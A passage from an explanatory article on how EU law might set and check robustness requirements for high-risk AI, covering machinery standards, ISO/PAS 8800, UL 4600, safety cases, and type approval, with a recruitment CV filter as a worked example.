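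Until the EU has machinery standards or common specifications on high-risk AI, machinery makers can gain the presumption of conformity by following the AI Act's standards or common specifications. None of these exist yet for robustness. The wording also leaves unclear whether the first machinery standard on any AI subject, such as logging, would end this option for all other AI subjects.

Supporters of the change say that applying two laws to the same machine is a burden. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. The record of machinery standards also supports this approach. The sector has committees for individual kinds of machine, inspectors who know the hazards, and devices that can stop a machine if its AI fails.

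The main argument against the change is that the EU removed the general requirements before anyone had written the replacements. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than abolishing them, but cautions that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. Separate rules could also diverge, so a company that sells the same camera system for robots, lifts and medical devices might eventually have to show the system's robustness in three different ways.

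By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can limit the AI Act's requirements for other products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, because their own laws protect people at least as well. Few of those laws contain anything as specific to AI as Article 15, so its robustness requirement should still apply to most of these products. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, already counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but no EU law provides an equivalent for robustness.

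### Standards for one sector

The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. A committee could respond to such a request with the AI equivalent of a type C machinery standard, naming disturbances and setting limits for X-ray readers or lift controls. But according to the preamble, these standards should build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited. If committees follow that order, a late horizontal standard on robustness will delay the sector standards too.

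Tamponi and colleagues propose a framework with three layers. Horizontal standards would set common terms and principles, such as the duty to state which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. Standards for each domain would identify the risks at every stage of an AI system's life and recommend suitable practices. A repository would hold current methods, and providers could add new ones and share what they had learned.

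The repository would help keep tests current, because a new one could be added within weeks. But its contents would be informative, so nobody would have to use the new test and passing it would give no presumption of conformity. Providers could also fill the repository with methods that suit their own products. An independent editor, such as a public laboratory, would have to remove tests that no longer worked. Tamponi and colleagues' design makes it easier to choose a good test, but someone still has to set the pass mark in the domain standard.

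Road vehicles already have something close to such a domain standard in ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, which ISO published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full ISO standard, so a committee can finish it sooner. ISO must withdraw it or convert it into another kind of document within six years.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two earlier vehicle standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The first covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and the second covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers identify what could go wrong for the vehicle and use this to derive safety requirements for the AI component. They then choose data that represents the expected conditions, test the component, and plan how to monitor it on the road.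 Finally, they use the results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The document's users all build road vehicles, so they share a set of hazards and a vocabulary for roads, weather and traffic. It still does not set a single acceptable error rate for detecting pedestrians. It also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because it isn't a harmonised standard and vehicles have their own approval law.

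The car industry could write this document because it had already spent years on functional safety. Recruitment has no comparable tradition of measuring how its tools harm people. A committee for recruitment software would first have to collect evidence about wrongly rejected applicants, whom employers rarely hear from again.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out a claim about a particular system, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that link the two. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators had to show the regulator how they would control the dangers of their own installation, instead of only following general rules.

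UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, applies the idea to autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. First published in 2020, it lists the topics a safety case has to cover but sets no pass mark for driving performance. It requires an independent assessment of the argument, and developers must monitor whether the argument's assumptions still hold once the product is in use.

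A safety case for the recruitment filter might claim that no more than 5% of its decisions change when a CV arrives as a scan. The argument could have these steps:

1. The provider tested 1,000 CVs in both formats, and 30 decisions changed. It can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate for such CVs is below about 4%.
2. The test scans resemble those that applicants send, because the provider collected them from five employers of different sizes.
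3. Employers send the provider a random sample of new scans each month, and it stops using the filter for scans if more than 5% of those decisions change.
4. A 5% rate is acceptable because a recruiter reviews every scanned CV near the cut-off.

A reviewer can challenge each step separately. The five employers may all be in one country, or the recruiter may confirm whatever the filter recommends. A test report would contain the figure from the first step but might leave out the rest. The safety case also shows where the value judgement is, because the fourth step needs a reason that people outside the company can examine.

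Safety cases take considerable work, because every system needs its own argument and a reviewer who knows enough to challenge it. Two reviewers may also disagree, so a safety case offers less certainty than a required distance listed in a table. And a provider that has already decided to sell its product has a reason to collect only favourable evidence.

A British air force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, and that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work. An AI provider that writes its safety case after finishing the product could easily make the same mistake.

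A harmonised standard could require a safety case and define what it must contain. The presumption of conformity would be dangerous if it covered the safety case's conclusion as well as its format. An authority would then have to presume that a system was robust because its provider had written an argument saying so.

### Approval before sale

The EU requires a public authority to approve cars and aircraft, rather than relying on self-assessment by the manufacturer. Under type approval, a car maker submits a representative vehicle and its documentation to a national authority, and a technical service tests it against detailed rules. The maker can then sell identical vehicles throughout the EU, and the authority checks that production still matches the approved type. The EU Aviation Safety Agency certifies aircraft designs.

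Prior approval would add most for systems such as the recruitment filter, whose provider would otherwise judge its own limits. An authority could refuse a filter that changed 25% of a shortlist. It could also compare applications from competing providers and raise its requirements as the technology improved. The provider would no longer have a presumption of conformity that others must disprove.

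But approval doesn't provide the missing way to measure robustness. On large aircraft, failures that would cause a crash with many deaths must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the calculation used earlier for machinery, showing this by testing alone would take some 3 billion hours without a failure. Aviation authorities instead rely on component analysis, redundancy and strict control of the design process, none of which gives a failure rate for a neural network. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, so it has to answer the same questions about robustness for aviation.

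Approval can also fail when a product behaves differently in the test than in use. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Those sold in Europe had type approval. The EU responded in 2018 with a stricter law that lets the Commission test vehicles already on the market and fine their makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. An AI authority would also need to test systems in service, without warning the provider.

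The number of systems is another difficulty. If an authority received 1,000 applications a year and each took one examiner 30 working days, it would need about 136 examiners with rare skills, assuming each worked 220 days a year and not counting updates. Approval would also have to include a plan for permitted changes, as it can for medical devices in America, so that routine retraining did not need a new application.

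The AI Act already contains a small step in this direction. The 2026 amendments make the Commission responsible for the pre-sale assessment of systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. These could include some biometric systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Commission will gain direct experience of deciding whether a system is robust enough, possibly before any standard defines what that means.

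### Revising the framework itself

The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 for a new Standardisation Regulation could make several of these routes easier to combine. If interim results could support conformity, providers could use an agreed method for producing damaged scans while the committee still debated limits. Other organisations could also write standards in urgent or highly specialised fields, such as attack testing. They would need the same public check as CEN and CENELEC, because otherwise the Commission would be giving up control to gain speed.

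The Commission also plans to revise the New Legislative Framework through a European Product Act. *Internal market and customs union*, a page of the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), lists a June 2026 publication on the act. The Commission's 2022 evaluation had suggested a more dynamic notion of compliance for products updated after sale. A revised framework could do this by, for example, tying the declaration of conformity to a software version or defining which updates need new tests.

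Such changes would not automatically apply to the recruitment filter, because the AI Act has its own rules on substantial modification. Unless the EU also amended those rules, the filter's provider could still decide in its own documentation how much the product may change before it needs a new assessment.
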